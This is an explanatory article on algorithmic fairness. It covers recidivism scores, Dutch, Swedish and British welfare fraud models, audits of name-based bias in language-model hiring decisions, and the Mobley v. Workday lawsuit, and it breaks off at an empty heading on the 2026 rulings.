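Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50%. The score flags 300 of the 500 people who will be back in custody and 200 of the 500 who won't, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, the base rate is 40%. The score flags 240 of the 400 people who will be back in custody and 160 of the 600 who won't, so the false positive rate is about 27%.

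So if base rates differ and a score flags some people wrongly, a score with equal PPVs can have equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates across the groups, but not both. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 40% at the same PPV, for example, would require lowering its false negative rate from 40% to 10%.

A perfectly calibrated score can also produce unequal error rates. Suppose a score takes only two values, 0.3 and 0.7, and in both groups 30% of people who score 0.3 and 70% of people who score 0.7 have a new arrest. A court detains everyone who scores 0.7, which is 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 250 of 1,000 in group B. The base rates are then 50% in A and 40% in B. The false positive rate is 30% in A (150 of 500) and 12.5% in B (75 of 600), while the false negative rate is 30% in A and 56% in B. This is the pattern in Broward County, and it arises here without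 any error in the score. Unequal error rates can therefore come from base rates alone, though this example doesn't show that they did in COMPAS.

### Which measure should govern

People who favour calibration argue that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues take this side. They attribute the gap in COMPAS partly to more Black defendants having prior arrests, which help predict new ones, and they argue that equalising error rates would sacrifice some public safety.

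With the two-value score, the court would have to release about 290 of the 500 people in group A who score 0.7 to lower that group's false positive rate to 12.5%, and about 200 of those released would be arrested again. The court could instead raise group B's rate to 30% by detaining 150 people in B who score 0.3, while releasing everyone in A with that score. Either policy treats people with the same risk differently because of their group.

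The case for equal error rates starts with the defendants who would not have reoffended. They did nothing to deserve detention, but in Broward County the Black defendants among them were about twice as likely as the white defendants to get a score that counted against them. Calibrating the score does not reduce that burden. Calibration also does not guarantee fair treatment, because a lender or court can use a calibrated but crude score that ignores information favourable to one group.

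Hellman's view that unequal error rates are grounds for suspicion seems the most useful one for an auditor. The gap in error rates in Broward County mattered a great deal because judges used the score in deciding who stayed in jail before trial.

Even if a score treats groups equally, it may still be too inaccurate to justify detaining anyone. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that COMPAS's separate score for violent crime had a false positive rate of 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants. In the Broward County data, 17.3% of people had a new arrest for violence, as did 47% of those the score flagged. Typically, only 2% to 5% of defendants are arrested for a violent felony before trial. At a base rate of 5%, a score of the same quality would be right about 18% of the people it flagged, so a court that detained everyone flagged would detain five or six people for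 each one who would have had such an arrest.

### When arrests misrepresent crime

All these measures compare the score with re-arrest. If the relationship between arrests and crime differs between groups, a score can pass any of these measures and still be unfair when judged against actual reoffending.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups commit another crime, but police catch 300 of them in group A and 200 in group B. The recorded base rates are 30% and 20%, so a score calibrated to re-arrest will rate A as riskier on average, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. An auditor who has only the arrest records cannot detect this. The auditor's error rates will also be wrong, because some people with no new arrest did reoffend. They make up 200 of 800 in B, or a quarter, and 100 of 700 in A, or one in seven.

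The direction of the skew in real arrest data depends on the crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, note ample evidence that minorities in the United States are more likely to be arrested for offences that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offences. Many researchers therefore test risk scores only against arrests for violence, where police have less discretion.

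Fogliato and colleagues checked whether violent arrests are a better measure, using almost 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, the rates were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests in areas with a larger share of Black offenders. The researchers suggest that police may devote fewer resources to crimes with Black victims, or that residents with good reason to distrust the police may cooperate less. Arrest rates also varied greatly between places and types of crime. A score trained on violent arrests could therefore understate the risk some Black offenders pose, while one trained on drug arrests could overstate it. The study could not include unreported crimes.

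Cofone and Khern-am-nuai challenge the claim that fairness constraints make risk scores less accurate, because arrest data are a weak measure of crime. They argue that if errors are measured against a biased label, a constraint that increases those errors may still bring the score closer to people's actual behaviour. This is possible, but whether it holds for COMPAS depends on how arrests are skewed. They also say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. That is disputable for violent crime, since Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that the racial make-up of offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of arrests.

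Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that models like COMPAS amplify the racial bias in their training data. But the data they call COMPAS's training data are records ProPublica collected on people COMPAS had already scored. Black defendants were the largest group in those records, so they were hardly underrepresented there, but the records don't show what data Northpointe used to build the score.

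A skewed label can also make an informative input harmful. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer to be arrested that many times there. But a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will give them the higher score, since police are more likely to catch them next time. The researchers prove that if, among people who are otherwise alike, an input is correlated with the label in one direction and with the real outcome in the other, then leaving it out of a model that is linear in that input improves predictions of the real outcome.

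The researchers tested this on data from 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. Because nobody knows who reoffended without being caught, they simulated the crimes. The model without neighbourhood was better when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, but the model with neighbourhood was better when they assumed that such people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. UK Biobank's blood tests could settle a comparable question about diabetes, but courts have no equivalent measure of crime.

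## Welfare fraud detection and selective checking

Courts cannot identify people who reoffend without being caught, but welfare agencies could check a random sample of claimants to estimate how common fraud is in each group. Instead, they mostly check people they already suspect, then use the results to train models that select whom to check next.

### How uneven checks distort the records

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claimants in each of two groups, A and B, and 5% of each group commit fraud. The agency checks 20% of group A and 10% of group B, choosing at random within each group, and a check always uncovers fraud if there is any. The 2,000 checks in A find 100 cases and the 1,000 checks in B find 50. The records therefore show fraud by 1% of group A and 0.5% of group B, although the true rate is 5% in both. In general,

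recorded rate = true rate × share checked

These are selective labels, meaning they exist only for the people the agency checked. If the agency treats everyone it did not check as honest, a model trained on the records will rate members of group A as twice as risky.

Suppose the agency then divides its next 3,000 checks in proportion to the scores. Group A again gets 2,000 checks and B gets 1,000, so the new records show the same two-to-one ratio and the error persists. If the agency instead checks the highest scores first, all 3,000 checks go to A. They find 150 cases in A and none in B, and a model retrained on that year's records would predict that nobody in B commits fraud. Lum and Isaac (2016) and Ensign and colleagues (2018) first modelled such feedback loops for predictive policing, in which software sends patrols to places with more recorded crime.

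Training only on people who were checked would solve the problem in this example, since 5% of checks found fraud in both groups. But real caseworkers do not choose whom to check at random. If they check members of A on a vague hunch and members of B only on strong evidence, a larger share of the checks in B will find fraud, and the model will learn that B is riskier. Selective labels can therefore make either group wrongly appear riskier.

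A random sample would help, but more records of the same kind would not, because ten times as many would show the same ratio. If the agency checked 1,000 randomly chosen people in each group, it would find about 50 cases in each, but it would also inconvenience some people it had no reason to suspect.

### Nationality and language in Dutch risk models

The best-known welfare scandal involving a risk model had a more direct cause than selective labels. The Dutch tax authority used a model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should examine, and one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many families fell into debt.

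The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. By then, a parliamentary committee had blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government had resigned. The model caused only part of the harm. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and they reclaimed a full year's benefit over small mistakes.

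Until 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score people already on welfare, and investigated hundreds of them a year as a result. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom working with the magazine *WIRED*, used freedom of information laws and the courts to find out how such systems work, and after two years had obtained Rotterdam's training data, code and model. The inputs included people's mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) report that the journalists ran the model on anonymised data about residents and found it biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

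Language can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The city told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The journalists did not have the results of the investigations, so they could show which characteristics raised a score but not how often the model was wrong about each group.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam started designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and wanted to avoid mistakes made elsewhere. In the city's usual process, caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would flag fewer applicants for investigation and be right about a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

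When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over immediately. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. It could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results, which is a reason not to read much into small differences.

The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The system sent any application with a score above 0.56 to an investigator.

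The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the case had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The data were unrepresentative because they described people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, while the model was going to score everyone who applied. This problem had little to do with the number of people from each group.

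The first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently by every measure the journalists calculated:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row favours non-Dutch applicants, and the others favour Dutch ones. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled as worth investigating. Because these base rates differ so much, the conflict that arose over COMPAS was bound to arise here too. The city chose to equalise the second row so that needless investigations would fall evenly on both groups.

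The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

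To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals among cases labeled worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and the label. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrong flags, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's own tests.

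Reweighting fixed one gap but widened others, including the one between full-time parents and other applicants. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate, and the city had not checked whether reweighting would affect it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing the results by nationality could leave bias against people with certain combinations of traits, such as migrant women in certain postcodes.

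The city's Participation Council, which includes people on benefits, objected to the whole project. It wrote in March 2022 that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its criticism persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age.

### The live pilot

Between June and August 2023, the city ran almost 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model in a live pilot. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

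The model flagged too many applications because more than half of the cases in its training data were worth investigating, which led it to overestimate how common such cases are among ordinary applicants. A higher threshold could have fixed this, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but would not necessarily have removed the bias, which is harder to explain. The weights had balanced the errors on older applications, but that balance was not guaranteed to hold for new applications from a different mix of people. Chance may also have contributed, since the 1,600 applications produced fairly few wrong flags in each group.

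The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city had no human decisions from the same months to compare with the model's.

Staff wanted perhaps another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

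Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, sees this as choosing to accept a different bias. He has a point, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. But the model had to outperform caseworkers to justify its cost, and it did not do so in the pilot. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

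Dutch researchers were still debating in 2026 whether to use algorithms to select people for fraud checks. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination completely by adjusting an algorithm, and that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

### Sweden: comparing the model with random checks

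The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, started using machine learning to select benefit claims for investigation in 2013. One model covered the allowance for parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2018 ISF, the body that supervises the agency, concluded that this model did not ensure equal treatment. From 2021 the agency refused Lighthouse Reports' requests for information about its models, and once withheld figures it had already published in its annual reports. The journalists eventually obtained data from ISF.

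The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017. The agency had used the model to choose 5,082 of the people investigated and had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random group makes these data unusually valuable because it shows how often people make mistakes, whether or not the model flags them.

The model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, although the random checks did not find more mistakes among women. It was almost 2.5 times as likely to select people with a foreign background as people with a Swedish background, and 3.3 times as likely to select people without a degree as graduates. Among people who had made no mistake, it selected women 1.7 times as often as men and people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as others. It was also more likely to miss mistakes by men, graduates and people with higher incomes.

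The case against the model is stronger for sex than for foreign background. If a model flags one group on weaker evidence than others, its flags should usually be wrong more often for that group. The model's flags were wrong slightly more often for women, as flagged men were 1.08 times as likely as flagged women to have made a mistake. But its flags were wrong less often for people with a foreign background, who were 1.2 times as likely to have made a mistake as flagged people with a Swedish background.

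Equal average mistake rates do not settle the question for women either. The model selected only about one applicant in 190, and one group can have more people at the highest risk even when both make mistakes equally often. The random sample was also small, with roughly 460 men and 590 women. If a fifth of applications contain a mistake, as in a random sample the agency used to estimate fraud, the comparison between men and women has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

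Nobody outside the agency can say whether skewed training data caused the disparities. The agency disclosed neither the code nor the inputs, and it refused to say whether it had trained its models on random samples. If it trained them on data from earlier targeted checks, a feedback loop could explain the disparities, but so could other factors.

The agency's definition of fraud is also questionable. When estimating the amount of fraud, it counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as intentional cheating, without investigating intent. Under this rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud. With a threshold of four days, the share would have been just over 6%.

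### The UK model and its fairness analysis

New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores these requests with a model trained on past claims and fraud referrals, as UKAuthority reports, and sends the riskiest to its staff. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

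The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain an internal analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, though the department said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. In July 2025 the department published a newer assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering the year to March 2025. The table shows how each group compares with a reference group. A referral counts as correct if staff then refused the advance.

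| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
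| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

People aged 66 or over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data because few people that old can claim Universal Credit.

The results for people aged 55 to 65 are the most worrying, because the model referred them far more often and those referrals were correct far less often. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as reliable as those of UK nationals. But if a similar share of each group's referrals is wrong, a group with 2.27 times as many referrals per request also faces at least 2.27 times the risk of a mistaken referral.

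The department considers a result good if both ratios move in the same direction. It therefore approved the results for couples, although their referrals were only a quarter as likely to be correct as those of single claimants. This suggests the model refers too many couples, but the test does not account for the size of the difference.

The test also depends on selective labels, because it counts fraud only among the people the model referred. The department sends some randomly chosen low-risk requests to staff, which could show how much fraud the model misses in each group, but its assessment gives no such breakdown. The assessment covers age but no other protected characteristic, such as race or disability, because too few of the people referred had answered the department's optional equality questions.

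### Testing the agencies' defences

The British and Swedish agencies both argue that a human always makes the final decision. This protects some people from losing money they are owed, but they are still investigated. When Lighthouse Reports asked the Swedish agency why it had created an equal-treatment test if being selected for investigation was no disadvantage, the agency replied only that doing so was appropriate.

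The British department has better evidence that the burden is small. Advances that staff approved after a referral took a median of one day longer than those paid automatically. Staff are not told that the model sent them a case or how it scored the request, which should reduce automation bias. But a minority of claimants may have waited much longer, and a day's delay matters more to someone with no money for food.

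The Swedish agency's equal-treatment test would catch only extreme disparities. In the first step, a group fails if its share of those selected is double or half its share of a random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the model could select about three and a half times as many women as men and still pass. A group that fails the first step can still pass if its share of the mistakes found is close to its share of the people selected. The model that ISF had criticised would have passed the test with the 2017 data.

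Both agencies also say that their models find more fraud than random checks do. DWP says the British model was 2.9 times as effective as a random sample. In a letter to MPs quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. It said its improved controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud. Finding more fraud does not make a model fair, because most of the people it wrongly flags may still come from a few groups.

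Some secrecy about how a model works may be justified, because claimants who knew exactly how it worked might be able to evade it. But that risk is a weak reason to withhold error rates by sex or age, which people cannot change to avoid a check. Amsterdam published its model's inputs, and its pilot failed for reasons unrelated to that disclosure.

### What regulators and auditors have decided

IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, opened an inquiry in June 2025, partly because of the Lighthouse investigation. Försäkringskassan replied in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful (IMY, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). Försäkringskassan said that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and that the absence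 data it now received from employers should make checks fairly accurate without the model (Computer Weekly, *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*).

Försäkringskassan still uses risk profiles. In *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), the agency describes one that compares sickness benefit payments with employers' pay records, and a pilot aimed at the 8% of people it holds responsible for 80% of deliberate wrong payments. It says that it assesses AI systems before use if they carry a risk of discrimination.

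*Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, found that seven agencies, including the social insurance agency Försäkringskassan, rarely investigate the risk of ethnic discrimination unless somebody complains. It also found that Försäkringskassan's human caseworkers tended to assume that people with foreign-sounding names spoke poor Swedish. They sent those people letters instead of phoning, which could delay their cases. The government agreed that discrimination could go undetected and told the equality ombudsman to help agencies look for it.

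The Public Law Project reports that in Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department promised to publish its analysis of bias, and in the 2025 assessment it committed to retraining the model to reduce disparities by age and nationality. But it saw only "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept using the model.

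The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, closed its inquiry in August 2026. After officials showed it classified evidence that nationality is not an input, it concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). The evidence rules out the direct use of nationality, which the Dutch authority punished, but not the use of proxies. The department's figures show that non-UK nationals are more than twice as likely to be referred, though they do not report EU citizens separately.

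## Hiring systems that learn from past decisions and text

Employers who train software on their own records have the same selective-labels problem as welfare agencies. They know how well the people they hired did the job, but not how the people they rejected would have done. A developer can avoid this gap by using the hiring decision as the label, but the model then learns to predict which applicants recruiters would choose, and they may not be the best people for the job.

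Many newer tools rely on large language models, which may never have processed the employer's records. Any bias in these models comes from the text they learned from and the training that followed.

### Copying an employer's preferences

Suppose that among equally qualified applicants, an employer hired 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The records don't include sex, but some women's résumés mention a women's college or sports team. A model trained to predict hiring would score those résumés at about 0.20 and the others slightly below 0.30. If the employer interviews only applicants who score above 0.25, it widens the original gap of ten percentage points by rejecting every woman whose résumé contains such a clue and interviewing all the other equally qualified applicants.

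The best-known case is a résumé-rating tool that Amazon started building in 2014. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Engineers removed the effect of particular words but could not be sure the tool didn't use other proxies for sex. It also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon abandoned it. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though Reuters reported that they had looked at its recommendations.

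People often cite the Amazon case as an example of unrepresentative data, and they may be right. If the models scored applicants by their resemblance to typical past applicants, a shortage of women's résumés could have lowered women's scores directly. But if the models learned from decisions that had favoured men, the bias came from the labels. Amazon published neither the models nor the data, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

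### Associations from text and later training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. If certain names appear more often near some occupations than others, or writers describe men and women in different terms, the model learns those patterns. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output, a stage called post-training. Post-training can weaken an association, leave it unchanged or reverse it.

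An employer that uses a language model to judge applicants may introduce a preference that its own recruiters never had, because the model can learn it from its training text. Deleting old hiring records would not remove that preference.

### The paired test

Economists developed a way to detect discrimination by human employers. They send out pairs of applications with the same qualifications but names that suggest different groups, and count how often each group gets a reply. Because the qualifications are equal by design, a consistent gap in replies must come from the names.

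In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Employers replied to about 9.7% of applications with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger study in 2022, using about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Black-sounding names lowered the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points.

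Testing a language model works the same way but costs far less. The tester gives it the same job posting and two versions of an application, one at a time, and asks whether to invite the person to an interview. Only pairs with different answers affect the gap:

gap = (pairs where only the white-sounding name gets a yes − pairs where only the Black-sounding name does) / all pairs

A name is an imperfect signal of race because it can also suggest a person's education, income or citizenship. The same problem applies to the experiments on human employers.

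### Fourteen language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a first phone interview.

The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, compared with the 1.6-point gap within employers that Gao and colleagues cite from the 2022 experiment. The model answered yes for only the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and for only the Black-sounding name in 443. If names made no difference, the two counts would be about equal, and chance would practically never produce a split that uneven.

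Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The two smallest of the nine gaps could be due to chance, since testing fourteen models makes a false positive more likely, but the other seven (0.61 points or more) remain significant when the researchers correct for this.

The researchers also compared male and female names on thirteen of the models. These are the results for six of them, in percentage points:

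| Model | Developer | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | OpenAI | 2.12 for white-sounding names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 1.04 for Black-sounding names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | 0.67 for Black-sounding names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Google | 0.37 for Black-sounding names | Not significant |
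| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | Not significant | Not significant |

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as methods improved, closer to it. This is plausible, because the associations in web text are unlikely to have reversed within a year or so. But they did not train any models, so they could not test this explanation. One model is also weak evidence about everything released in 2023. Release date does not explain all the differences between models either. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had no significant gap.

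A model can have a gap of zero and still be influenced by names. Among the later models, the number of pairs with different answers ranged from 547 (2.3%) to 3,643 (15%). If these differences favor each group equally often, the gap is zero, but the applicants in those pairs still win or lose an interview because of their names.

The test was also far simpler than real recruitment. The models received the employer's name, the job title, the place and the date, but not the job's requirements. They had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning of the newest OpenAI models. Many of the fourteen models are small and cheap. An employer might well use them to screen thousands of applications, but they don't represent the most capable models.

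### Where the other audits agree and clash

A language model can favor women when choosing whom to hire but favor men when setting pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 the same 120 résumés under different names or pronouns. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire candidates presented as women, and they generally rated them as more qualified. Yet all but GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer them less money. Across all industries, the pay gap was less than three cents on the dollar. Instructions to be fair did not reliably reduce the bias.

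The hiring result is closer to the fourteen-model audit's results for later models than to its result for GPT-3.5, which favoured men. The résumés and prompts differed, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found lower salary estimates for women. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each sex in six racial or ethnic groups. They then asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. DeepSeek's model estimated about 2% more for men, although a DeepSeek model in the other audit invited more women to interviews.

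Names were only part of the reason. The female versions also had a title such as "Mrs.", female pronouns and words such as "empathetic", while the male versions had words such as "decisive". The researchers chose this wording because people often describe women and men in such terms. They then separated the two kinds of cue in an experiment on 300 résumés and four models:

| Model, in the role of an ordinary recruiter | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded wording |
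|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% |

GPT-4o-mini estimated higher salaries for people described in stereotypically male terms, but a test that changed only the name would have shown no significant gap. In the expert role, stereotypically male wording again raised all four models' estimates, while the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect only in Llama.

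The audits' findings on race are much less consistent. Keita and colleagues compared every pair of racial groups within each sex, making 30 comparisons per model. In the recruiter role, 19 of these were significant for GPT-3.5 but none for Llama. The models often failed to identify which group a version was meant to represent. They classified the white versions as white only 8% of the time, so some of the differences may reflect how obvious a person's background was.

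Results from earlier studies that Keita and colleagues review are just as mixed. In one, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. An average over all Black-sounding names could hide the lower scores for Black men, because a preference for Black women would offset them. Another found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates once the prompt contained realistic details about the employer, despite instructions to avoid bias.

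By contrast, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found little or no bias by name in any of the four models they tested in *Can AI Judge You?*. The names on the résumés signalled race, ethnicity and, for Indian surnames, caste. The study used 210 résumés, far fewer than the fourteen-model audit, where most of the gaps were below two percentage points. When a model had to choose between two résumés, their order significantly changed which one it picked.

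The audits make it hard to defend a general claim that language models discriminate against Black applicants or against women, because the direction of any bias depends on the model, the question and the cue. The most consistent finding is the small pay gap in favour of men, but two of the seven models in the study by Gerszberg and colleagues were exceptions.

### From a name test to a product

Roy and colleagues argue that an audit of a hiring product should cover the whole configured system, including its prompts, screening rules and output format. An employer might remove names before the model receives the application, or combine the model's score with other scores. An outsider who tests GPT-5.4-mini learns little about a hiring product unless the vendor discloses that the product uses that model, and how.

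Name tests also miss the proxies that may matter most. Both versions in a pair have the same career history, so software that deducts points for a two-year break in employment will treat them identically. But people who have been ill or looked after children are more likely to have such a break, so the software would reject more of them. A product can therefore pass every name test and still put a protected group at a disadvantage. Tests that use other cues, such as awards related to disability, cover some of what name tests miss.

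People may also correct or ignore the software. But Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model's biased recommendations changed résumé reviewers' decisions, so human review is not a complete safeguard. To measure a deployed product's effect, a researcher would need records of real applicants' demographic groups, scores and outcomes. The main American lawsuit over hiring software has partly been a dispute over such records.

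### Mobley v. Workday: from the filing to the first rulings

Workday sells software that employers use to receive, sort and screen job applications. On 21 February 2023, Derek Mobley sued the company in federal court in California. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and he alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability.

According to the court's July 2024 order, Mobley alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform and had been rejected every time (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024)). He said he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He said another rejection was for a job with much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for that company. He claimed that Workday's tools reflected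 employers' biases and relied on biased training data, and that personality tests on the platform could reveal mental health conditions.

Workday replied that it was a software vendor, and that the laws Mobley relied on apply to employers and employment agencies. In January 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but let Mobley rewrite it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, then backed him when Workday tried a second time to have the case dismissed.

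In July 2024, Lin let the disparate impact claims go ahead but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an *agent* of the employers. The federal laws define an employer to include its agents, and an employer cannot escape them by handing hiring to someone else. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she found that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation about training data, made it plausible that the rejections were automatic and on improper grounds.

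At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the conduct they describe would break the law. Lin therefore did not rule on whether the training data were biased.

In May 2025, she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 or over could join if Workday's AI features had scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications. In July she extended this to features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Mobley later added three more plaintiffs and a claim of sex discrimination.

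### The rulings of 2026

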